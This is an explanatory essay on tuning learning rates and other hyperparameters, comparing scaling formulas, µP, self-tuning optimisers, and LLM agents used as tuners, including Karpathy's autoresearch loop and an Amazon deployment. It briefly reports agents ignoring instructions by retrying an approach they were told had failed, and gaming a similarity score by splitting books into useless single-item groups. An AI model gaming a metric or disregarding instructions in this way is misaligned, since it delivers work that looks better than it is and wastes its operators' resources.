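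$$\eta = 1.79\, N^{-0.713} D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\, D^{0.571}$$

where $\eta$ is the best peak learning rate, $B$ is the best batch size in tokens, $N$ is the number of weights without the embeddings, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of data:

$$\eta = 1.79 \times (10^{9})^{-0.713} \times (10^{11})^{0.307} \approx 0.0016$$

$$B = 0.58 \times (10^{11})^{0.571} \approx 1.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

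That makes about 90,000 updates. Doubling the size of the model lowers the rate by 39%, and doubling the data raises it by 24%.

Li and colleagues had kept this case out of the fit to use as a test. They trained 120 models of that size with different settings, and the formula's choice came within 0.09% of the lowest loss among them. Formulas from earlier papers gave losses 0.4 to 1% above the lowest. The comparison somewhat favours the Step Law, because all the models ended training at a fixed, very low learning rate, while most of the older formulas came from runs that ended at a fraction of the peak rate. Li and colleagues show that the older practice makes lower peak rates look best. The loss is also nearly flat around the optimum, so a formula can get very close to the lowest loss even if its learning rate is some way from the best one.

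A year later, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that the best learning rate instead falls with more data, in proportion to $D^{-0.35}$. Doubling the data would lower the rate by 22% under this formula, but raise it by 24% under the Step Law.

Zhou and colleagues fixed the batch size at 4 million tokens and measured the loss while the learning rate was constant, before any decay, whereas Li and colleagues let the batch grow with the data and included the decay. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that some ways of growing the batch make the best learning rate rise with the amount of data. This may account for the sign, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Under Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule, the best rate is proportional to the square root of batch size divided by training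 tokens. If the batch grows according to the Step Law, that ratio still shrinks, and the best rate falls by about 14% with each doubling of the data.

Newer formulas are meant to account for batch size more carefully. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law that predicts the loss from model size, number of updates and batch size as separate terms, so a user who cannot use the best batch size can estimate how much higher the loss will be with another.

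*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a recent model report, fits its own formula for the learning rate and finds that the result depends strongly on which text is used to measure the loss and on the kind of formula fitted. For a batch of 33 million tokens, it gives a learning rate of $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$. A formula published with Laguna, another model that uses the Muon optimiser, gives $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ after a rough correction for its different schedule. The remaining factor of 1.6 may do little harm if the loss is flat enough in that range, but it is a large gap for a formula meant to replace a search.

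### Optimisers that set their own step size

D-Adaptation is an optimiser that tries to find the learning rate during training. It builds on a result for an idealised problem, in which the loss surface is shaped like a bowl, the gradient is never longer than $G$, and training lasts $K$ steps. The best constant learning rate is then

$$\eta = \frac{R}{G\sqrt{K}}$$

where $R$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. If $R$ is 10, $G$ is 2 and $K$ is 10,000, the rate is 0.05. An optimiser can estimate $G$ from the gradients it computes, but nobody knows $R$ in advance, because that would mean knowing roughly where the best weights are. D-Adaptation starts with a tiny guess, typically one millionth, computes from the gradients so far a distance that $R$ must at least have, and raises the learning rate as this lower bound grows. *Prodigy* (2023) introduced a weighted version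 that adapts faster.

The formula is only a guide for neural networks, because their loss surfaces aren't shaped like a bowl. D-Adaptation and Prodigy also remove only part of the tuning. They find the overall scale of the learning rate, but their developers still recommend a warmup or decay, which requires the user to decide beforehand how long training will last.

Schedule-Free AdamW removes learning-rate decay, though the user still sets a base learning rate. The optimiser keeps one set of weights that it updates as usual and another that is a running average of the first. It computes gradients at a point between the two and returns the average as the finished model. Averaging smooths out the jumps that a high learning rate causes, as decay does. The method does not require a planned number of steps, so the user can stop training whenever the model is good enough.

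### The AlgoPerf competition

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how fast an optimiser trains quite different networks to a fixed level of quality on fixed hardware. Its first competition had eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting ad clicks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 18 entries from ten teams.

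The competition had two tracks. In the externally tuned track, entrants supplied one search space for all the tasks. The organisers drew five settings from it for each task, ran them as if in parallel and counted only the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. In the self-tuning track, an entry got a single run. It could use the same settings everywhere or adjust them as it went, but time spent adjusting them counted as training time. In return, it had three times as long to reach the target.

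Distributed Shampoo won the externally tuned track and trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned variant of Adam. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how weights in the same layer affect one another. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track by about 8% and was the only entry in that track to beat the baseline.

The self-tuning winner was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned track's baseline, which had five tries per task, on the seven tasks that both could train. This is probably the best result for the view that tuning can be made unnecessary. However, the self-tuning winner would have come eighth in the externally tuned track, and Shampoo was about 24% faster than it on the seven tasks that both trained. Some of that difference comes from Shampoo being a better optimiser rather than from the extra tries.

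Prodigy and similar methods did worse. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested a range of optimisers that need no learning rate. With the default settings from their papers or code, only one optimiser reached a target, and on only one of the eight tasks. The researchers then searched 200 combinations of the remaining settings, such as weight decay and momentum, for one that worked well across all the tasks. With the settings from this search, Prodigy and a similar method called Mechanic reached four or five targets, but they still ranked slightly below an ordinary Adam variant tuned by the same search with its learning rate included. Removing the learning rate had not made it noticeably easier to find good values for the other settings.

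### One setting for every task

A later round with nine tasks and 13 entries shows the limits of a fixed default. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), Schedule-Free AdamW again came first, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-placed entry was nominally a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, but more or less by accident it behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix phases in a second, slower form of momentum. The entry's settings spread this over 500,000 steps, but the training runs lasted at most about 113,000, so the slower momentum hardly affected training. An entry that did use it came twelfth.

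To see how much tuning each task separately would help, they tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers on every task. They scored speed as the time allowed divided by the time needed. With the best single setting for all nine tasks, NadamW (the Adam variant from the baseline) scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. With the best setting for each task, NadamW rose to 1.51 and Muon to 1.97. NadamW is therefore the better choice unless each task can be tuned separately, in which case Muon is better. The gains are probably a little overstated, because the best of 100 runs on one task is partly due to luck and some of the times are extrapolations.

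The learning rate was one of the two most important settings in nearly every case, and its best values differed even between similar tasks. Two of the nine tasks involve training speech-recognition networks on the same recordings. For NadamW, the learning rates in the top 5% of settings for one network hardly overlapped with those for the other. No fixed default learning rate can be very good for both networks unless the optimiser adapts to the network in some other way.

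### Where transfer breaks down

µP avoids this problem by staying within one family of models. Yang and colleagues warn that settings may not carry over to different data or a different task. Even within a family, later work has found several gaps.

The results on weight decay suggest that µP works for a different reason than its theory gives. At each step, the common version of AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. When µP divides the learning rate by 16, this shrinking slows by the same factor unless the weight decay rises 16-fold, say from 0.1 to 1.6. Several teams had noticed that learning rates transfer well only with this correction, and Kosson and colleagues took measurements to find out why. µP's rule assumes that updates line up with the inputs and that the weights do not, which is true at the start. This difference mostly disappears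 early in training, after which wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights. In the long run, that relative size depends on the learning rate times the weight decay, so raising the weight decay cancels the effect of µP's lower learning rate. On this account, µP mainly acts as a longer warmup for wide networks, and a long enough ordinary warmup can largely replace it.

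Batch size and training length need rules of their own. Yang and colleagues found in small experiments that settings carried over reasonably well to larger batches and longer runs, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found that they did not. Under their square-root rule, training 16 times as long with the same batch size requires a quarter of the learning rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* still lists longer training as a major challenge.

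In the largest direct comparison, µP did worse than a fitted formula. Zhou and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. They set the learning rate of one model with 4 billion weights by their formula, and that of a second copy by µP with the published extensions for depth, weight decay and training length. After 500 billion tokens and a final phase on better data, the first model answered 43.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second 42.2%. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. The formula also did better throughout training with 12 billion weights. The differences are small, and they may come from how the extensions work together rather than from µP itself. But the µP settings came from a model half the size of the 4-billion one, which is not an especially large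 jump in scale.

Zhou and colleagues think modern networks need µP less. Their models used QK-Norm, the rescaling of queries and keys that ended the loss spikes in Marin's large run, and the models' internal values did not grow with width even under standard rules. When they removed QK-Norm, the values grew as Yang and colleagues had described. They also found that separate learning rates for four parts of the network brought no gain over a single one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, whose models also had QK-Norm, did find a gain from separate settings. They tuned 13 types of component separately in a model with 50 million weights, and a model tuned with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. The same separate settings still sped up training by a factor of 1.32 in a run with about 600 times the compute. They also tuned settings other than learning rates, such as weight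 decay, momentum and the size of the starting weights, which may explain the gain.

All these experiments train models from scratch on fixed data. Yang and colleagues say that µP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the danger is overfitting. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, differs even more from these experiments, because the training data change as the model does. A law fitted to the loss on fixed text gives little reason to expect a particular learning rate to be right for reinforcement learning.

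### Who does the work instead

Somebody still has to tune the small model. For the language model BERT, Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million weights. This search used about as much compute as training the largest BERT once. µP reduced the compute needed for the search, but people still chose which settings to search and over what ranges.

Somebody also has to derive the rules, and a new architecture or optimiser can require new ones. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* covers transformers that keep their internal vectors at a fixed length. The learning rate did not transfer at all in the original design, but it transferred almost perfectly after the researchers worked out a new parametrisation. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* covers networks that combine a transformer with another kind of layer,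 and *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) covers optimisers that, like Muon, treat a layer's weights as one matrix. Deriving such rules is harder than trying a few learning rates, and fewer people can do it. Experts also make mistakes, as the one in CompleteP shows, and a user who copies a faulty rule may never notice.

Much less of this work is needed, though, because one derivation can serve everyone who uses the same kind of network. Microsoft released µP as a software package, and anybody can put two numbers into the Step Law. Networks are also becoming less sensitive to their settings. QK-Norm contributes to this, and Dey and colleagues found that the exact learning rate mattered much less than in their short test runs when they trained with a realistic amount of data, a well-tuned weight decay and a suitable batch size.

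For a standard transformer trained with AdamW on ordinary text, a developer can probably take most settings from published rules and check them with a few small runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* used a newer optimiser and its own data, and still trained a series of models with 5 and 10 billion weights to find its learning rate. Researchers who invent a new architecture or optimiser have no derived rule or fitted formula for it yet, so they have to tune it to find out whether it is any good.

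## The view that search algorithms and AI agents can take tuning over

Anyone tuning a network that no published rule covers still has to run trials, and some researchers think a program can do this for them. Tuning suits automation unusually well because each trial can be judged by a single number, a trial takes only minutes if the model is small, and a bad choice wastes only one trial. Tuning should therefore be among the first parts of AI research that people can automate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, holds a broader version of this view. He expects AI agents to be able to improve "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*).

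Automated machine learning, or AutoML, was promoted with a similar promise before language models could write code. A user would supply the data, and a program would choose the model, its architecture and its settings. AutoML's tools include random search, Bayesian optimisation, Hyperband and neural architecture search, which tries out network designs. Some methods reuse results from earlier tasks so that a new task needs fewer trials. But these programs choose only among options that a person has listed in advance. If the fix isn't on the list, as QK-Norm would not have been for Marin's team, more trials won't find it. Many practitioners also kept tuning by hand.

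### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Karpathy presented autoresearch, a small program in which a language model does the tuning by editing code. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads a text file of instructions, the training script and the results of earlier experiments. The instructions set out the goal, what the agent must not change and when it should stop.
2. The agent edits the script, which has about 630 lines. It can change a learning rate, but also the architecture, the optimiser or the training loop.
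3. The script trains a small language model for five minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, measures the validation loss in bits per byte.
5. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the new script becomes the starting point for the next edit. Otherwise the agent goes back to the old one.

The fixed five-minute limit makes trials easy to compare and allows up to 288 a day. But it also makes the results depend on the hardware and the short training time. A larger model gets fewer updates within the limit, so the search favours models that learn quickly on that particular processor. Locking the evaluation program stops the agent from lowering the loss by changing how the program measures it.

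Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small model from nanochat, his open project for training language models. Kahn reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. Some of the 20 may have seemed to help the first model only by chance, but the speedup on the larger model, which wasn't used to select them, shows that not all of them did.

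Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the program on company data and posted that 37 experiments overnight had improved his model by 19%. That gain is less impressive if the model was poorly tuned to begin with.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, which also runs experiments in a loop and keeps what works. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. The critics are right that the loop is not new, but what the agent can change and how it decides what to try are. One can test whether these differences help by having an ordinary search program tune the same training script and comparing the results.

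### How TPE and CMA-ES choose the next trial

The two strongest conventional methods in such a test are likely to be ones that learn from earlier trials. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) splits the finished trials by result into a small good group and a larger bad one. It estimates how densely each group's trials lie in each part of the search space, then draws candidates near the good trials and runs the one with the highest ratio of good density to bad density. If a learning rate of 0.03 is three times as common in the good group as in the bad one, while 0.1 is half as common, TPE will prefer 0.03. A trial that runs out of memory joins the bad group, which steers later trials away from similar settings.

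CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) does not predict losses at all. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and moves the cloud towards better settings:

$$x = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here $x$ is one candidate, $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ is its overall size and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each setting varies and which settings vary together. After each round of trials, CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones. It stretches $C$ along the directions where those candidates lay. It also increases $\sigma$ if $m$ has moved the same way for several rounds and decreases it if the moves cancel out.

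For example, take two settings, depth and learning rate, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the centre at (0.50, 0.50). Four trials give these results:

| Depth | Learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.984 |
| 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.990 |
| 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.982 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | out of memory |

If CMA-ES keeps the best two trials and weights them equally, the centre moves to (0.37, 0.64). Both trials were shallower than the old centre and had a higher learning rate, so $C$ changes to make that combination more common in the next round. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the trials, so a failed trial is ranked last.

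### Nine methods on Karpathy's task

Ferreira and colleagues ran nine methods on the autoresearch task, each three times for 24 hours. Four were TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC, a Bayesian method that uses a collection of decision trees as its surrogate. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate. Another two were agents, one that read the history of trials and proposed values for the 14 settings, and one that rewrote the whole training script, as Karpathy's does. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

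The table shows the lowest validation loss each method found, averaged over the three runs. The starting loss was about 0.991. Qwen3.5 is an open language model, used here in versions with 0.8 billion and 27 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are commercial models.

| Method | Language model | Best loss | Standard deviation | Trials out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
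| Centaur | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
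| LLAMBO, original version | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings | Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9910 | 0.0001 | 19% |

With Qwen3.5, the conventional methods clearly did best. The agent that tuned 14 settings barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Editing code worked better, but only with a capable model. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 achieved nothing by editing code, and the cheap Gemini Flash-Lite wrote scripts that failed in about 90% of trials.

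Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 did not quite match TPE by editing code, and that Centaur with the smallest model beat every conventional method. Both differences are 0.0002, while results vary by about 0.002 from run to run, so with only three runs each, these are ties. Centaur's lead with Opus 4.6 is larger, at 0.0029, a little over twice its standard error.

They also conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than searching widely, and the best methods did mostly have low failure rates. The original version of LLAMBO gave its language model all the earlier failures, but the model still proposed settings that ran out of memory nearly half the time, which suggests that it did not learn the memory limit from them.

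However, the failed trials took up little of the search time, because each ended within 30 seconds. Random search started 568 trials in its 24 hours and completed about 250 of them, while TPE completed about 280. The failures therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two. A high failure rate is probably mainly a sign that a method doesn't learn from its results. A low rate doesn't prove that a method does learn, since the agent with 14 settings avoided failures by staying close to its starting values.

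The comparison helped the language models in one way and put them at a disadvantage in others. Ferreira and colleagues counted only training time, not the computing the models used to make proposals. This omission matters when a trial takes five minutes, but much less when it takes a day. But they also switched off Qwen3.5's extended reasoning and gave none of the models any tools. The code-editing agent had to return a complete working script in one answer, without looking anything up or testing it first. Karpathy's agent, which had internet access, reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials, though on a different processor.

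Every method that used the fixed list also depended on people, who had set the ranges and the starting values.

### Combining CMA-ES with a language model

Centaur is based on the idea that a language model has useful knowledge of neural networks but tracks results poorly, so it is combined with CMA-ES, which tracks results well but lacks that knowledge. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with the mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can then replace the proposal, and it nearly always did. CMA-ES updates its sampling distribution with the results of all trials, including those where the language model chose the configuration.

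Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES for this because its state is easy to put into a prompt. The centre $m$ is an ordinary configuration, $\sigma$ is a single number, and $C$ is a table with a labelled row for each setting. TPE's densities would be harder to describe in words.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a total batch size of 133,143, with the processor handling 61 examples at a time. The language model changed these to 131,072 and 64, powers of two that suit the hardware better. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3 and switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory. The trial had the lowest loss in that run up to that point.

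The language model's proposals may not have been better on average. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, it chose 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded less often than those of CMA-ES. It may still have helped by moving CMA-ES's search towards sensible regions. The final loss with CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 in the best run to 0.9829 in the worst, and Centaur varied much less. Giving the language model more control led to worse results. When Qwen3.5 27B chose 80% of the trials, the loss fell only to 0.9902.

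### More runs and newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues updated the comparison with more runs and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Over eight runs, TPE averaged 0.9755. The agent with 14 settings, which had done badly with Qwen3.5, reached 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7. The code-editing agent reached 0.9753 with Opus 4.6. These four results are practically the same, so the original conclusion that agents do badly with a fixed list of settings applies mostly to weaker language models.

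Centaur with Opus 4.6 kept its lead, at 0.9738. If the two methods were equally good, a lead this consistent over TPE would happen about one time in 18. But Centaur averaged 0.9764 with Opus 4.7 and 0.9780 with Sonnet 4.6, both slightly worse than TPE. With five runs for each of these, it is hard to tell whether the hybrid works especially well with Opus 4.6 or was lucky with it.

The results on this task give some support to Karpathy's critics. Opus could rewrite anything in the script, but it did about as well as TPE, a search algorithm that could adjust only 14 numbers and had no knowledge of neural networks. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the results are better read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

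### When only a few trials are possible

The methods in this comparison had about 300 trials or more, which is practical only for small models. With ten trials, a method that learns only from results has little data, so knowing roughly what a good learning rate is should matter more.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found such an advantage with LLMTuna, a tuner they built for their experiments on training language models with artificial data. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives all earlier trials, a description of each setting and a summary of the training code, and returns a value for every setting. The search ends after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row bring no real improvement. In a test with eight settings, LLMTuna reached a loss of 0.9780 on its tenth trial. TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808, which it reached on the 22nd.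 (These losses come from a different setup, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.)

This is a single comparison on one configuration, and LLMTuna's prompt included the information that three of the eight settings, depth and two learning rates, accounted for most of the result. TPE had the same ranges and starting values but not this information. Part of LLMTuna's advantage may therefore come from the researchers' own experience. The ability to use written advice is a real advantage of language models over TPE, but it still depends on a person who knows what advice to give.

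*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, covering 30 published research projects from image recognition to reinforcement learning. Each method received the result of one starting configuration and then ran five more trials, usually with a tenth of the original training. A score of 0 matches the starting result, and 1 matches the project's published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

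These scores make the conventional methods look worse than they are. Huai and colleagues scored the last of the five trials instead of the best. The last trial of a random search is just another random draw, and anyone using the method would keep the best one. TPE typically runs about ten random trials before it uses any results, so with only five it may have done nothing but sample at random. The agents also read the training logs and a description of the task.

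The test gives better evidence that agents use the results of their trials. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of the five trials from Qwen3-32B, an open model, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. Sonnet 4.6 improved on the starting configuration in 23 of the 30 projects. It scored lower on the four projects that involved large language models, averaging 0.120.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer measure, which combines the best final result with how quickly the method reached it. Its tuning tasks involve small standard models, such as a classifier for breast-cancer data. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, while the best conventional method, a form of Bayesian optimisation, scored 0.432 and TPE scored 0.344. The same language model scored 0.519 without tools or the ability to run code, so most of the agent's lead came from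 the model's own proposals.

Much of the agent's success seems to come from knowing what the settings mean. When Chen and colleagues replaced the names of the task and its settings with neutral labels on six tasks, including some from chip design and databases, the agent's score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. With famous datasets, a language model may even remember settings that worked for others, which is useful in practice but would help less with a network nobody has trained before.

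If language models help mainly by giving the search a good start, a conventional method should be able to take over later. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mix of tasks. An agent that ran the whole search scored 0.569. When the agent made only the first proposals and TuRBO, a Bayesian method that searches one small region at a time, did the rest, the score was 0.570. TuRBO alone scored 0.475.

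Giving the agent a Bayesian optimiser as a tool worked less well. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes Sara, an agent that can consult a surrogate model before each decision, on the grounds that text summaries of past trials give no reliable measure of uncertainty. When Chen and colleagues gave their own agent tools adapted from Sara, its average score over eight tasks fell from 0.589 to 0.538, although it improved on some of them.

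Chen and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, but on only one tuning task. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617, almost the same as the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.616. Bayesian optimisation scored 0.585, which beat three of the seven language models. A stronger model may have little left to gain on a problem this small.

### Twelve weeks of autoresearch at Amazon

All these tests use either few trials or trials that need little compute. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's book-recommendation team used Karpathy's loop for real work, with more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

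Their larger system turns each book into a list of 128 numbers, so that books the same customers buy end up with similar lists. The team scored it by how often a customer's next purchase was among the six most similar books. One trial took 9 to 19 hours on several processors. Engineers had spent four weeks building and tuning the system by hand and had reached a score of 3.79%.

An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, which only matched the engineers. An agent that could rewrite the training script reached 4.17%. The team then added a second language model that corrected each script before it ran, and the score rose to 5.48%. A third model suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled. Its most useful suggestion was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. With all three models, the system reached 6.90% on its best day of test purchases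 and averaged 6.18% over eleven days.

Most of this gain came from outside the usual list of hyperparameters, which supports Karpathy's side of the argument about AutoML. But the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would give, because the stages ran in sequence and later agents had more results to build on. The scores are also based on past purchases, and Amazon was still testing whether customers would buy more.

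On a second system, which sorts books into groups and subgroups, the agent changed only settings and architecture and raised a measure of how similar the books in each group are from 0.348 to 0.691. Trials took less than an hour, and engineers had spent only two or three days on the starting version. This probably explains much of why the agent found so much more to improve there than in a system with four weeks of work behind it.

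The agents also failed in ways that would not show up in a five-minute trial. One agent tested training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, although its instructions said that this had already failed. Another run lost eleven experiments in a row because the evaluation program kept timing out, until a person intervened. Before the team added the model that corrects scripts, a bug left a job running on a single processor for over ten hours. Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering work, but their total oddly includes experiments that the agents wasted.

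The hardest failure to fix was that the agent raised the similarity score by creating more and smaller groups, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The team restricted the number of levels and added measures of genre and group size. In more than 150 experiments, no configuration met all three targets. The engineers concluded that further tuning would not help, so they designed a step that rearranges the groups after training.

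## The view that computing power and judgement limit AI research more than tuning does

Amazon's engineers overcame the problem with the book groups by judging that more tuning would not help, and making that judgement is a different kind of work from tuning. On one view, AI research consists largely of such judgements and of waiting for scarce processors, so even perfect automatic tuning would speed it up only a little. Someone can hold this view and still think that agents tune very well.

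### Amdahl's law

The argument borrows a rule from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share $p$ of some work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes ten weeks and tuning takes up two of them, so $p$ is 0.2. If tuning becomes ten times faster, those two weeks shrink to one working day and the project takes 8.2 weeks, a speedup of 1.22 times. If tuning becomes instant, the project still takes eight weeks, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.25 times.

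| Share of the work that speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

Only time that holds up the project belongs in $p$. An agent can't shorten a training run, and a researcher who writes code during a trial isn't waiting for it, but an agent can save the time between trials. Trials on Amazon's larger system take about 14 hours. An engineer who starts one each working day completes five a week, while an agent that starts each trial as soon as the last one ends completes twelve on the same processors. At that rate the processors are never idle, so a faster agent couldn't complete any more.

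Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which may make the estimate too low. Suppose a laboratory can choose between two equally useful kinds of project. The first takes four days of other work and one day of tuning, and the second takes one day of other work and nine days of tuning. The laboratory picks the first kind, so tuning is 20% of its work. If tuning becomes instant, those projects take four days instead of five, which is the 1.25 from the formula. But the second kind now takes one day, so a laboratory that switches to it works five times as fast as before. A fair comparison of twenty architectures, with separate tuning for each, might be a project of this kind. It is hard to say how many others people have never tried because the tuning would take too long.

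The estimate could also be too high. Some people tune by hand partly to understand their models, and if a program did the tuning, they would have to spend time getting that understanding another way.

### Decisions that take little time

How long a task takes is a poor guide to how much it matters. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their tasks by how easily AI could take them over. Writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than choosing research directions and interpreting results, which require deep reasoning about new situations. Owen notes that this high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity.

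Amdahl's formula counts an hour of planning the same as an hour of debugging, but an hour spent choosing the wrong question can waste the following month, however quickly agents run that month's experiments. Marin's team faced a similar decision when the loss of their 32-billion-weight model began to spike. Deciding to continue took little work compared with the training run but committed them to weeks of computing.

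The eight interviewees disagreed about how much automation would help. Two expected that within five years agents would run whole experiments from a plain description. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this might cover half of their work or more, and automating exactly half would at most double their speed. One of the others called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight expected automation in those five years to centre on implementation, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

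### Labour and computing as inputs

Economists describe the same kind of limit with a production function, a formula for the output that given inputs yield. Here the output $Y$ is research progress. The inputs are labour $L$, which is the thinking, coding and tuning that people or AI systems do, and the computing power $K$ available for experiments. With equal weights on the two, the usual form is

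$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad \text{where} \quad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily computing and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory minimising its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by $\sigma$ per cent. When $\sigma$ is 0, neither input can replace the other, just as a second driver is useless without a second lorry.

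Take $\sigma = 0.5$, which makes $\rho$ equal to −1, and start with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Ten times the labour then gives

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

Unlimited labour gives only 2. This is Amdahl's law with $p = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, so the two arguments coincide at this elasticity. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
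|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below 1, the two are complements, and the gain has a ceiling no matter how many agents a laboratory runs. If it is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. The equal weights are also an assumption. With a weight of 0.2 on labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 1.25, the same as the gain from instant tuning in the ten-week project.

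### The dispute over the elasticity

Epoch AI has argued that computing will probably be the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which disputes this position, quotes Epoch's reasoning that if the inputs to AI research are complements, an acceleration driven by better software alone can last only until computing runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where complements are common. The article also gives Epoch's example, an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights, that would cap the gain at about fivefold.

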